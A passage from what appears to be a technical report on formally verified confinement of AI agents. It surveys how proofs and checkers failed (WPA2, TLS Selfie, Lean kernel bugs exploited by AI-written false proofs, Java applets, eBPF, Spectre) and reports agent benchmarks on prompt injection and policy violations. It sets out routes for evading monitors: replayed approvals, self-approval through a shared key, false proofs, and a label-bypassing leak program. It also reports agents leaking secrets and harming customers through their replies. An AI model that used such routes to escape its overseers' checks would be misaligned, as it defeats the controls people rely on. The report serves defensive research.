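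*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which was enough to hide the attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption layer. It included only one of the protocol's several counters, the one for group keys, which encrypt broadcasts, and wrongly assumed that this counter never goes down. It also described each handshake as a single pass from first message to last, without the repetitions that let a laptop install a key twice. Changhua He and colleagues had written that their 2005 proof covered various ways of recovering from failures, yet the attack exploits the recovery from a lost message. A proof checker would not have helped, because the problem was in the model rather than in the steps of the proof.

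The repair took more than one attempt. The IEEE, which publishes the standard, added a countermeasure, and *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) describes how to bypass it. The attack uses messages meant for devices in power-saving mode to make the victim reinstall an older group key after installing a new one.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes repeated messages, power-saving mode and the danger of reusing packet numbers. Without the patches, the model reproduced the attacks. With two of the patches, Tamarin, an automated prover for protocols, could establish that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. One patch forbids a client to reset the packet number of a key it is already using, and the other makes the client delete the group key before it goes to sleep. Cremers and colleagues neither found nor ruled out further ways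 to make a client reinstall a group key. Their proof covers only the standard, so it does not cover Kr00k, a flaw in some Wi-Fi chips that kept transmitting after a client had disconnected.

The false premise was that a client installs each key only once. A monitor that manages budgets can fail in the same way. Suppose a manager approves up to 200 dollars in refunds. The monitor loads the approval, sets the amount spent to zero and sends a confirmation. One proof shows that only managers can issue approvals, and another shows that the agent cannot spend more than a loaded approval allows. If the confirmation is lost, the approval service resends the approval, and the monitor loads it again and resets the amount spent to zero. An agent that has already spent 200 dollars can then spend another 200, although both proofs still hold. An agent that can overload the connection could cause this deliberately.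 To prevent this, the monitor has to keep a record of the amount spent under every approval it has ever loaded, because if it checked only against the latest one, it could still reload an older one.

### A TLS client that talks to itself

TLS encrypts most web traffic. Researchers formally analyzed version 1.3 while its designers were still working on it, and several teams published security proofs. The two sides of a connection usually identify themselves with certificates, but they can instead use a pre-shared key, a secret both received beforehand. If a message passes a check with this key, the receiver concludes that the other holder sent it.

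That conclusion can be wrong when a machine acts as both client and server with the same key, as Drucker and Gueron showed in *Selfie* in 2019. Suppose machines A and B share a key and either can contact the other. A opens a connection to B, but an attacker intercepts A's messages and sends them back to A. A's server program answers because the messages pass the check. A's client program then completes the handshake as if B had answered, though B has received nothing. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

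Nadim Kobeissi, who later reported the faults in libcrux, had co-written one of the TLS proofs. The nadim.computer blog post *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) explains why two models missed the attack. One model's specification was too weak because it counted authentication as correct even if the key connected a client to itself instead of a server. The other model made an extra assumption about the environment, that only one client and one server share each key. This assumption rules out the attack, but the TLS standard did not require it.

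Kobeissi argues that the attack matters little in practice, because an application that receives its own messages will usually treat them as corrupt and close the connection. The proofs mainly covered far more damaging attacks that had broken earlier versions of TLS, and none was presented as ruling out this one. Drucker and Gueron, however, point to proxy servers and peer-to-peer networks, where every machine may act as client and server at once. In *selfie attack*, a message to a mailing list, Rottenkolber (2019) reports finding the same weakness in a design based on Noise, a related family of protocols. This confirms that developers build such systems, although Rottenkolber does not mention an actual attack. Some applications would also fail to notice the reflection. For example, a storage server that sends its partner the query "Do you have file 17?" could receive and answer the query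 itself, then delete the only copy.

In *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (July 2022), Housley, Hoyland and colleagues stated the hidden assumption that exactly one client and one server know each key and that they never switch roles. The repair was to instruct operators either to limit each key in this way or to include both parties' identities in the exchange. Housley, Hoyland and colleagues also described a more general attack in which A, B and C all hold the same key and an attacker redirects A's connection from B to C without A noticing.

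When a company uses one agent to supervise another, it assumes that the supervised agent can't approve its own actions. Suppose a shop requires a second agent to approve refunds above 100 dollars, and its monitor accepts any approval with a valid signature. If both agents sign with the same key, the first can approve its own refunds. The monitor's proof still holds, since it guarantees only that every large refund has a signed approval. The shop can give each agent its own key and have the monitor check which one signed.

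### False proofs in Lean

The three protocol proofs failed because of their premises, but in July 2026 the proof checker itself failed. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and written in Lean, the proof assistant on which LeanGuard relies. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel, the part that checks each proof, accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

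The false proof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and another in nanoda, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When a data type contains itself inside another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees, the kernel builds a simplified helper definition. The helper left out any parameter that the data did not use, so the kernel never checked what an author had put there. A malformed expression in that place could lead to a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's normal input stage would have rejected the expression, but a program that runs inside Lean can bypass that stage and send definitions straight to the kernel. Nanoda did inspect the expression, but when an expression reads a field from a record, the old version did not verify that it was the right kind of record.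 The false proof used an expression that the old nanoda would accept and put it where the kernel did not check.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix an hour later. They released it the same day, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). In an August 2 security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) lists only versions up to 4.31.0 as affected and says that no stable release contains the fix. Lean's release notes contradict both claims, so users of 4.32.0 and 4.32.1 also need to upgrade.

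More kernel flaws came to light within weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, which can let a false proof through, including the Collatz one. Two of the five affected even users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes more. In one, the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, and the result of a new check could depend on the order of earlier ones. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this bug with the help of the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different false proofs that exploited it, both of which Nanoda rejected.

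Another flaw was in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a proposition, and this time nanoda accepted the false proof too. The developers' fix initially missed a second copy of the faulty code elsewhere in the kernel.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a flaw outside Lean's kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` option runs compiled code and accepts the result as proven. Trail of Bits could therefore use it to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and they derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction.

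| Flaw in Lean | Where it lay | Did nanoda catch the false proof? | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished expressions in hidden definitions | Kernel | Not reported | 4.32.1 (July 22) |
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz disproof) | Kernel | Not before nanoda's own fix in July | 4.32.2 (July 28) |
| Equality answers that depend on earlier questions | Kernel | Yes | 4.33.1 (August 21) |
| Misjudged propositions | Kernel | No | 4.33.1 (August 21) |
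| Memory error when a 32-bit counter overflows | Runtime | Yes, because it does not use Lean's runtime | 4.33.1 (August 21) |
| Wrong piece of text (Trail of Bits) | Compiled library code | Not reported | 4.34.0-rc1, a preliminary release |

The Trail of Bits flaw affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, but readers can detect its use. Lean can list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, and `native_decide` adds one. That list would not have exposed the Collatz flaw, because Lean reported no unproved assumptions when Brossard used that flaw to prove that 0 = 1.

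Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too. Rushby's low estimate of the risk from faulty proof tools dates from 2009, when people wrote proofs and had little reason to deceive the checker. AIs now look for such bugs, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more cases like the Collatz disproof because, as Brossard quotes him, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

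As with other redundant safeguards, a second checker helps less against an author who searches for flaws than against accidental errors, because such an author needs only one exploitable flaw in each checker. If each checker has a 20 percent chance of containing one and the flaws are independent, there is a 4 percent chance that both do. The author then needs a single proof that exploits both flaws, as the Collatz disproof did. But the flaws may not be independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

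Old versions of proof checkers are a further weakness. Lean's developers test many checkers against a public collection of false proofs. The current versions of Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject the false proof in *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, but version 4.28.0 of the kernel accepts it.

For a confined agent, the premise is that nobody who would gain from a false proof can influence what the checker reads. LeanGuard largely meets this condition if its developers write the proofs themselves, because a kernel bug would then matter only if an honest mistake triggered it. The condition fails if the company lets the agent write proofs about the monitor that confines it. It can also fail if the monitor's code uses packages from strangers, because building a Lean project can run code from those packages. None of these reports describes a deployed monitor that passed its check because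 of a false proof.

### Failures without a total

These cases cannot show how often proved systems fail in this way, because nobody has counted the proved systems. Four failures would be 10 percent of 40 systems but 0.1 percent of 4,000. The systematic bug searches at least examined a chosen set of programs, whereas case reports exist only because someone found an attack and considered it worth publishing. That is more likely for a famous protocol than for one shop's monitor.

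Some failures also take years to surface. Lowe's attack appeared 17 years after the protocol, and the attack on WPA2 came 12 years after the proof. Anyone counting in 2016 would have listed WPA2 as a success. But people rarely report attacks that a proof prevented. Kobeissi credits the formal work on TLS 1.3 with ruling out whole classes of attacks that had broken earlier versions, but nobody can say how many of those attacks would have succeeded against TLS 1.3 without that work.

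The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for bugs. Lean's developers fixed a series of soundness bugs in July and August 2026, after capable AI models had begun searching for them. Some of the faulty code predated that search, so the increase in reports does not mean the kernel had become less reliable.

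## What happened when types and static checks confined hostile programs

Case reports explain single failures, but not how a check holds up under years of attack. TACIT dates from 2026 and has no such history, but Java, the Linux kernel and web browsers do. All three have accepted programs from strangers and relied on the rules of a programming language, or on analysis of the code before it ran, to prevent damage. An attacker could write the whole program, as TACIT's designers assume an agent could.

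### Java applets

An applet was a small Java program that a web page sent to a visitor's browser. It could contact the site it came from, but it was not supposed to read the visitor's files. These restrictions depended on type safety, which prevented an applet from turning a number into a pointer or treating an object of one class as an object of another. An applet also could not access a class's private fields. One private field held the Security Manager, the component that decided whether to allow sensitive operations, so an applet that emptied this field would have switched off every check.

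When an applet called Java's library to open a file, the library called the Security Manager, which examined the chain of methods that had led to the request. The library's own classes had every permission but the applet did not, and the Security Manager refused the request if any caller in the chain lacked permission. The library could make exceptions. For example, a library method that had to read a font file to draw text for an applet could mark the read as privileged, and the check then ignored the callers behind that method.

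Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016) collected 87 attack programs and reduced them to 61 distinct ones that worked (*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*). Of these, 56 bypassed the Java sandbox completely. Many exploits used several weaknesses.

| Weakness | Exploits that used it (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Use of internal library classes that are off limits to applets | 32 |
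| Loading of classes that the applet should not be able to load | 31 |
| Creation of a new class with full permissions | 31 |
| Access to private fields and methods through reflection, which lets programs inspect classes as they run | 28 |
| Confused deputies in the library | 22 |
| Library methods that vary their behavior with their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, an alternative to reflection | 21 |
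| Type confusion, or objects rebuilt from stored data in a state that should be impossible | 9 |
| Library code that runs the attacker's code with full permissions | 7 |

Only four of the 61 exploits involved type confusion, the direct failure of type safety. Most attackers went through the library. Some library methods skipped a permission check if their immediate caller belonged to the library, and some library classes would call a method the applet chose. An applet could avoid the check by calling such a method through one of those classes. Nine exploits used library code that looked harmless to a reviewer because it seemed able to call only methods of its own class, but that restriction had no effect on static methods, which do not belong to any particular object. Holzinger and colleagues conclude that changing the methods that depend on their immediate caller would have stopped 22 of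 the 61 exploits.

TACIT expresses an agent's permissions as types, which a reviewer can see, but its library could develop the same weakness. Suppose the refund shop adds a helper that holds the refund capability and runs whichever operation the agent names. If the helper's author has exempted it from safe mode, the compiler will accept the agent's program, and the agent can issue refunds without holding the capability.

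Like the case reports, this sample can't give a failure rate, and 52 of the 87 exploits came from one security company. But according to a 2016 press release from Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the study, Java was criminals' most common means of attack in 2013 and 2014.

Java's library became harder to secure as it grew. Java 1.0 had eight packages of library code, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire the Security Manager. Later versions had dozens of permissions and hundreds of permission checks. Some permissions allowed a series of safe operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission. Application developers had to list which permissions their code needed, and it was easiest to grant every permission.

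Browsers stopped supporting applets, and in 2025 Java's developers permanently disabled the Security Manager in JDK 24, as OpenJDK's *JEP 486* had proposed. They said that few programs used it and that it took a lot of work to maintain, so the decision alone does not prove that the confinement had failed. They recommend isolating the entire Java runtime with containers or virtual machines. Scala programs normally run on that runtime, so a TACIT operator who wants a second barrier now has to set one up outside Java.

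### The eBPF verifier

eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could damage the whole system, so the kernel first runs a static checker known as the verifier. It follows the possible paths through the program and accepts the program only if every path it explores is safe.

To check a memory access, the verifier computes which values each register (one of the program's 11 variables) could hold. It tracks a range of possible values and records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. Suppose a register's range is 2–6 and its bits are 01x0, where x is unknown. Only 4 and 6 fit that pattern, so the verifier narrows the range to 4–6. If the program then adds 10, the range becomes 14–16. The verifier would reject the use of this number as a position in a 16-byte buffer, where positions run from 0 to 15, because the number could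 be 16. If the program first tests that the number is below 16, the verifier lowers the upper limit to 15 on the branch where the test passes and accepts the access there.

This analysis is sound if it never leaves out a value that can really occur. Write γ(a) for the set of numbers that a description a covers, f for an operation such as addition, and g for the verifier's version of it. Then soundness requires

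**f(γ(a₁), γ(a₂)) ⊆ γ(g(a₁, a₂)).**

If g breaks this condition, the verifier may compute a range of 0–15 for a number that is really 5,000, and a hostile program can use the difference to reach the kernel's memory.

*Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2023) describes Agni, a tool that translates this part of the kernel's C code into logical formulas and tests the condition automatically. The researchers used it on 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and found 27 previously unknown bugs. Unrelated patches had since removed them, and the newer versions passed. As far as the researchers knew, none of the bugs had an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, so the catalog understated how often the check had been wrong. A full run of Agni originally took between hours and weeks. By the time of the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024), it took minutes in most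 cases, and the developers could run it regularly on new kernels.

The proofs now extend to a preliminary version of Linux 7.1, but they missed a fault that persisted for over three years. In *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) attribute this failure to the soundness condition, which concerns only values that can occur. No values can occur on a path that no execution can take, so the condition holds there whatever the verifier does.

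Suppose a register must hold 15 and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older verifier used only the register's range, 0–15, so it analyzed the impossible branch. There it computed a range from 15 to 10, replaced this with "any value", and could then reject the program because of code that would never run. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid programs from the networking tool Cilium after a reboot, and a whole cluster of servers lost its connections. This fault blocked safe programs rather than admitting dangerous ones, but staff whose agent keeps getting blocked this way may switch the checker off.

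Agni covers only value tracking. The verifier as a whole has no formal specification, and its size more than doubled in four years, according to *SafeBPF* (2024).

A correct verifier would still accept some harmful programs. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bugs that the verifier does not detect. In one case, a program that reported users' commands filled only part of a buffer but passed on all of it, including leftover values that looked like kernel addresses. The verifier had checked that the program was allowed to use the buffer but had not checked whether its contents were fit to send. Using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, the Heimdall system found and repaired nine such bugs in real programs, and developers have confirmed and fixed eight of them.

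The verifier also rejects many safe programs. A research extension called BCF lets users supply a proof that a rejected access is safe, and a second checker in the kernel examines that proof. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in this checker's roughly 5,000 lines of C while formalizing it. The checker accepted some proof steps without checking them. One of its rules was correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for a computer's fixed-size numbers, where 64 × 2 can come out as −128. The researchers used that rule to build a false proof that the checker accepted for any claim. AI tools audited the C code, and the researchers confirmed each bug.

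Their replacement, Keel, has machine-checked proofs that it accepts only valid proofs, handles memory safely and finishes in a limited time. In tests on 1,588 real program files, it loaded the same 1,226 as BCF's checker and was 1.3 times as fast overall. Its trusted computing base still includes the eBPF verifier, which generates the claim to be proved, and the C compiler. If an agent supplied proofs with its programs, checking them would require a checker at least this good.

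Linux distributions have largely stopped relying on the verifier to restrain ordinary users. Most already allowed only privileged users to load eBPF programs by default when Gupta's patch *bpf: Disallow unprivileged bpf by default* (2021) made this the kernel's default too. Gupta cited the risk of attacks that exploit speculative execution. Cascardo's *Disable unprivileged BPF by default*, written for Ubuntu, gave the broader reason that many security problems had been found over the years even though the programs were "restricted and verified". Administrators can reverse the default, but STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must disable access to the network bpf system call* (2026), part of a security guide for Red Hat's Linux, requires them to keep the restriction. Since most eBPF programs now come from privileged users, the verifier's recent record is weaker evidence of how it would perform against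 attackers.

### Spectre and the move to separate processes

Gupta's patch was a response to Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. While a processor waits for data from memory, it often predicts the result of a test and carries on. If a program checks that an index lies inside an array, the processor may read the array element before it has the result of the check. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the contents of its cache, a small, fast memory. A program can work out what the discarded instructions read by measuring how long later reads take. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports the weakness in processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, which are in billions of devices.

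Type safety doesn't prevent this leak because a type system describes what a program does under the rules of its language, and under those rules the forbidden read never happens. A proof of type safety treats two runs as identical if the program's variables have the same values, even if the processor's cache differs, and that difference reveals the secret. The proof is still correct, but the assumption that the hardware reveals nothing beyond the results defined by the language is false.

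In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues worked on attacks and defenses for V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. They concluded that in most programming languages with access to a clock, a well-typed procedure can read all the memory of its own process. Their demonstrations read more than 1,000 bytes per second in C++ and more than 10 in JavaScript with an imprecise clock. At 10 bytes per second, a program that has located a 32-byte encryption key can copy it in about three seconds.

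They also measured what it would cost to repair this in software:

- Making the processor wait at every branch slowed a JavaScript benchmark by a factor of 2.8.
- Forcing array indexes into the permitted range by arithmetic cost 10 percent, and a more general version cost 19 percent. Neither stopped every variant.
- Less precise clocks did not solve the problem, because a program can amplify a small time difference until it is measurable.

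One variant of Spectre exploits reads the processor performs before an earlier write has taken effect. None of the software remedies the researchers could think of stopped it. The repairs made to V8 were also fragile. An engineer accidentally removed some of them by adding an optimization.

Chrome's developers therefore began running code from different websites in separate processes, relying on the hardware to keep one process out of another's memory. A hostile page may still read everything in its own process, but another site's passwords are no longer there. This protection has limits too. On some Intel chips, one process could influence the guesses the processor made for another, until Intel changed the chips' internal software.

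A TACIT server would have the same weakness if it kept classified letters in the process that runs the agent's programs. The `Classified` wrapper stops every read that Scala's rules describe, but not a read that the processor later cancels. The agent might be able to time the server's answers even without a clock in the language. McIlroy and colleagues attacked browsers rather than agent servers, and TACIT's restrictions could make the programs needed for such an attack harder to write. The shop could reduce the risk by keeping each customer's letters in a separate process and running any function that works on them in that process.

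Canceled instructions can reveal data but cannot issue a refund, so rules about actions are less exposed to them than rules about secrets. But if canceled instructions revealed the staff password, the agent could use it to issue refunds on the staff's web page.

### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a compact program format for running untrusted code in browsers and on servers. A WebAssembly program can access its surroundings only through functions that the host provides, which resembles TACIT's use of capabilities. *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026) explains that the runtime checks the program's types, usually translates it into machine code, and calls the host's functions when the program needs a file or the network. The translator is part of the trusted computing base. Cranelift, the translator that the Wasmtime runtime uses,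 has about 200,000 lines of code and is considered lightweight.

This layer does have faults. *AndroWasm* (2026) cites a 2023 vulnerability in Wasmtime's code generator as an example of a compiler bug that undermines the guarantees even though the language's rules are correct. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) reports that researchers who searched for known bug patterns found new bugs in several runtimes, including Wasmtime and Wasmer.

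The sandbox also protects only the host. C programs keep their memory errors when compiled to WebAssembly, and *WADE* (2026) points out that WebAssembly lacks several defenses that ordinary programs have, such as randomized memory addresses. An attacker who cannot leave the sandbox may still change data inside it and bypass the program's own checks. If the shop compiled its refund check from C and put it in the same sandbox as the code that reads customers' letters, a malformed letter could disable the check without touching the server. The check belongs in a separate sandbox or in the host.

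### What carries over to confined agents

These attacks matter more for TACIT than for Cedar or LeanGuard, because most of them require the attacker to supply code. An agent that can only name a tool and fill in its arguments cannot cause type confusion in Java or control the processor's speculative execution in the same way. Confused deputies and forgotten side effects are still possible.

A type-confined agent also has a much narrower interface than an applet had. More than half of the Java exploits combined several steps, and a smaller library offers fewer combinations. The shop's agent needs orders, letters and refunds, not Java's reflection or its means of loading new classes. This should remove many of the weaknesses that Holzinger and colleagues found, provided the shop keeps the interface small. Java's library and the eBPF verifier both grew as users asked for more features, and users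 of a useful agent will ask for more too. A narrow interface doesn't fix flaws in the compiler, the runtime or the processor underneath.

Agents can attempt attacks more often than humans can. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 0.01 percent in 100 attempts and 63 percent in a million. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent may learn from a failed attempt what to change in the next. A gateway can keep its error messages vague, but TACIT's agents need the compiler's messages to correct honest mistakes.

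Attackers of Java and Linux could install the same software at home, practice for months unnoticed, and release only an exploit that worked. An agent may not have this advantage. If it has to experiment on the shop's server, it leaves a record of rejected programs, and the operator can stop it after a suspicious series. The operator loses that protection if the agent can run its own copy of the checker, for instance on a test machine where developers have let it act freely.

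## Experiments with agents under formal confinement

Researchers test confined agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. AgentDojo includes hostile instructions hidden in the emails, reviews and bank records that an agent reads. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench simulate customer service, with a written policy, a database and a language model playing the customer. DTap contains attacks on agents in fields such as travel, finance and medicine.

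### Secrets behind types

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a directory of passwords and confidential documents. In one mode, TACIT sealed the secrets in its `Classified` wrapper. In the other, the agent's code received them as ordinary text. Each of two models ran 131 trials per mode. Of these, 120 combined an ordinary task with one of ten injection attacks. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency.

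Neither model leaked a sealed secret. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials (1.5 percent) and MiniMax M2.5 in 11 (8.4 percent). These rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. MiniMax leaked secrets in 3 of the 120 injection trials but in 8 of the 11 trials with malicious requests, so its rate would have been about 38 percent if half the trials had been malicious requests.

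The protection did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary tasks with sealed secrets and 83.3 percent without them, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with them and 88.3 percent without. Sonnet's gain may be partly an artifact, because without them it sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

Zero leaks in 131 independent trials would still be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3 percent, and these trials were not independent because they reused the same 12 tasks and 10 attacks. The type checker's rules give a better reason to expect no direct leaks than the count does. The researchers looked for secret content in the agent's output, so they would have missed a leak through timing.

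In tests of TACIT on AgentDojo's four standard sets of tasks with two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, one injection succeeded in 1,926 trials. The user had asked o4-mini-high to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word. AgentDojo searches the answer for the rival hotel's name, so it counted the attack as a success.

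Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. The type system worked as designed, but the attacker's text still reached a person who might act on it. If a customer of the refund shop asks what others think of a product, the agent could pass on a planted review that sends her to a fraudulent website, without misusing any capability.

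Writing typed programs did little harm to the agents' performance. On τ²-bench, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming tasks, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent when it wrote Scala. These runs measured whether agents can work in the language, not whether types enforce a customer-service policy.

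### The cost of tracking data

CaMeL, which separates the planning model from untrusted text and labels each value with its source, also stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. Odersky and colleagues, using figures from CaMeL's developers, report that one of 963 injections succeeded with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The share of tasks CaMeL completed varied far more. On the travel tasks, it completed 74.3 percent with o4-mini-high but only 1.4 percent with Gemini, while TACIT completed 64.3 percent with Gemini. On the office tasks with o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 81.4 percent and TACIT 52.9 percent. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, which is true of some task sets but not these.

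CaMeL has difficulty partly because its planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions do not specify the output format. An ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. For CaMeL, the researchers had to add the formats to every description, as CaMeL's developers had done, and they consider this a modest, one-time job.

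The data policies also reduce task success. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A success rate for CaMeL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the checks were on.

Garby and colleagues also describe a way to leak a secret past the labels. A program along these lines tells a stranger whether a bank balance is high:

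```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(stranger, "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and receives a "secret" label. The line `rich = False` then never runs, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and CaMeL lets the email through. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The stranger learns the answer either way. CaMeL updates labels only on the branch the program takes, so it does not detect this difference between the two runs.

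A hostile letter could not insert this program, but a customer who got the planner to write it could learn something about another customer's record.

A second leak comes through the loop that restarts a program after an error. The label tracking does not cover this loop, and whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt can leak one bit, so 14 attempts would be enough to reveal a four-digit code.

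Garby and colleagues built an alternative, with machine-checked proofs in Lean that its interpreter's labels account for such flows within a run. With its checks always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proofs do not rule out a run revealing information by failing to finish. The language also has a command for marking untrusted data as trusted, and people must review each use of it.

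### Forbidden calls and flagged episodes

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 τ²-bench tasks with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with LeanGuard refusing calls without explanation, and once with LeanGuard explaining which rule a refused call had broken. Each condition therefore had 1,390 episodes, or complete conversations.

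Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, across 28 episodes, and with LeanGuard they executed none. Most of the 33 calls broke a rule about the order of events, such as the requirement to look up a booking before changing it, or about the current state of a record. The true number without a guard may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterward whether customers had consented.

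Sankar and colleagues point out that this zero is guaranteed by design, because LeanGuard executes only calls that its policy allows. It confirms that the monitor checked every call in the test, but does not show whether the policy is right. The same problem affects their comparison with two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, which let forbidden calls through in 1.6 and 2.6 percent of episodes, because the researchers counted violations using LeanGuard's own rules, which the other two guards were not built to enforce.

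As a second check, the largest Qwen model read the conversations and judged whether any executed call had broken the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7 percent of episodes without a guard, 5.6 percent with bare refusals and 6.5 percent with explained refusals. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the guarded episodes that the judge flagged.

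The researchers examined the 88 flagged episodes from the runs with explanations. They also sorted all 182 flagged calls from both guarded conditions by the type of objection:

| What the judge objected to | Flagged calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, although LeanGuard had a matching confirmation on record | 71 |
| A condition that LeanGuard checks against records the judge did not see | 37 |
| Transfer of the customer to a human, for which LeanGuard has no rule | 23 |
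| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests, for which it has no rule | 23 |
| Consent to an action for which it requires no confirmation | 18 |
| Other behavior without a rule | 5 |
| Calls that only read data | 5 |

Some of these objections were mistakes. For example, the judge objected to 18 activations of phone roaming, although the records showed that the customer's line was abroad.

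Other objections exposed gaps in the formal policy. It had no rule against transferring a customer to a human too early, or against starting an exchange before collecting all the items the customer wanted to exchange. It also did not limit the total mobile data an agent could add to an account over several calls, the same loophole as in the refund shop's first rule.

The 71 disputed confirmations are harder to classify. The judge may have misread the conversation, or the recorded confirmation may have been wrong. Sankar and colleagues found some incorrect records, including an approval that omitted the customer's limit on the payment. A separate model call had produced the confirmations in place of a real confirmation screen. Suppose a customer writes, "Yes, exchange it, but don't charge me more than 20 dollars," and the glue code records only "yes". The monitor would then correctly allow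 a charge of 50 dollars.

The researchers do not estimate how many of the flagged calls were real violations. The judge can also miss violations, and it graded some of its own work because it was one of the tested models. The true rate of remaining violations could therefore be higher or lower than 6.5 percent.

The glue code also blocked legitimate work. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, 72 failed because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices. This fault did not allow any forbidden actions.

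Overall, the agents solved 72.7 percent of the tasks without a guard, 68.9 percent with bare refusals and 70.9 percent with explanations. The 1.8-point difference between having no guard and having one with explanations could be due to chance, but success on the retail tasks fell by 7.9 points even with explanations.

### Harm in the reply

The DTap tests come closer to measuring harm that the rules permit, because the benchmark has its own criteria for a successful attack. Sankar and colleagues ran seven of its 14 domains. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks, in which the malicious instruction is part of the user's request, fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and that of attacks hidden in other text fell from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

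Much of this protection came from a policy that allowed almost no changes. The agents could read public data and the customer's own records, but they had no authority to book, pay or send anything. Of the 1,918 harmless cases that an agent solved without the guard and failed with it, 810 first failed because the agent lacked permission for a change. In another 992, LeanGuard had blocked the agent from registering the patient, which the medical tasks required. In finance and law, every attack and every harmless task failed, as they would have with the agent switched off.

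Telecom is the fairest test because its harmless tasks rarely require changes. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. A policy that allowed ordinary bookings and payments would probably let more attacks through.

LeanGuard did much less against attacks that only need the agent to write something harmful. In customer service and travel, the success rate of these attacks fell from 41.0 to 30.2 percent. In medicine, direct attacks that required a tool call, such as ordering an unnecessary test, all failed. Direct attacks that could succeed through the reply alone, such as a manipulated diagnosis or advice that ignored an allergy, still succeeded in 21 to 37 percent of cases, depending on the type of attack.

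Despite LeanGuard, 289 of the 6,051 scored attacks (4.8 percent) succeeded. LeanGuard had allowed no tool calls in 158 of these and only calls that read data in the other 131. The agents caused harm through their text, by misstating bills, inventing company policies, abusing customers and asking for passport or card details under false pretexts.

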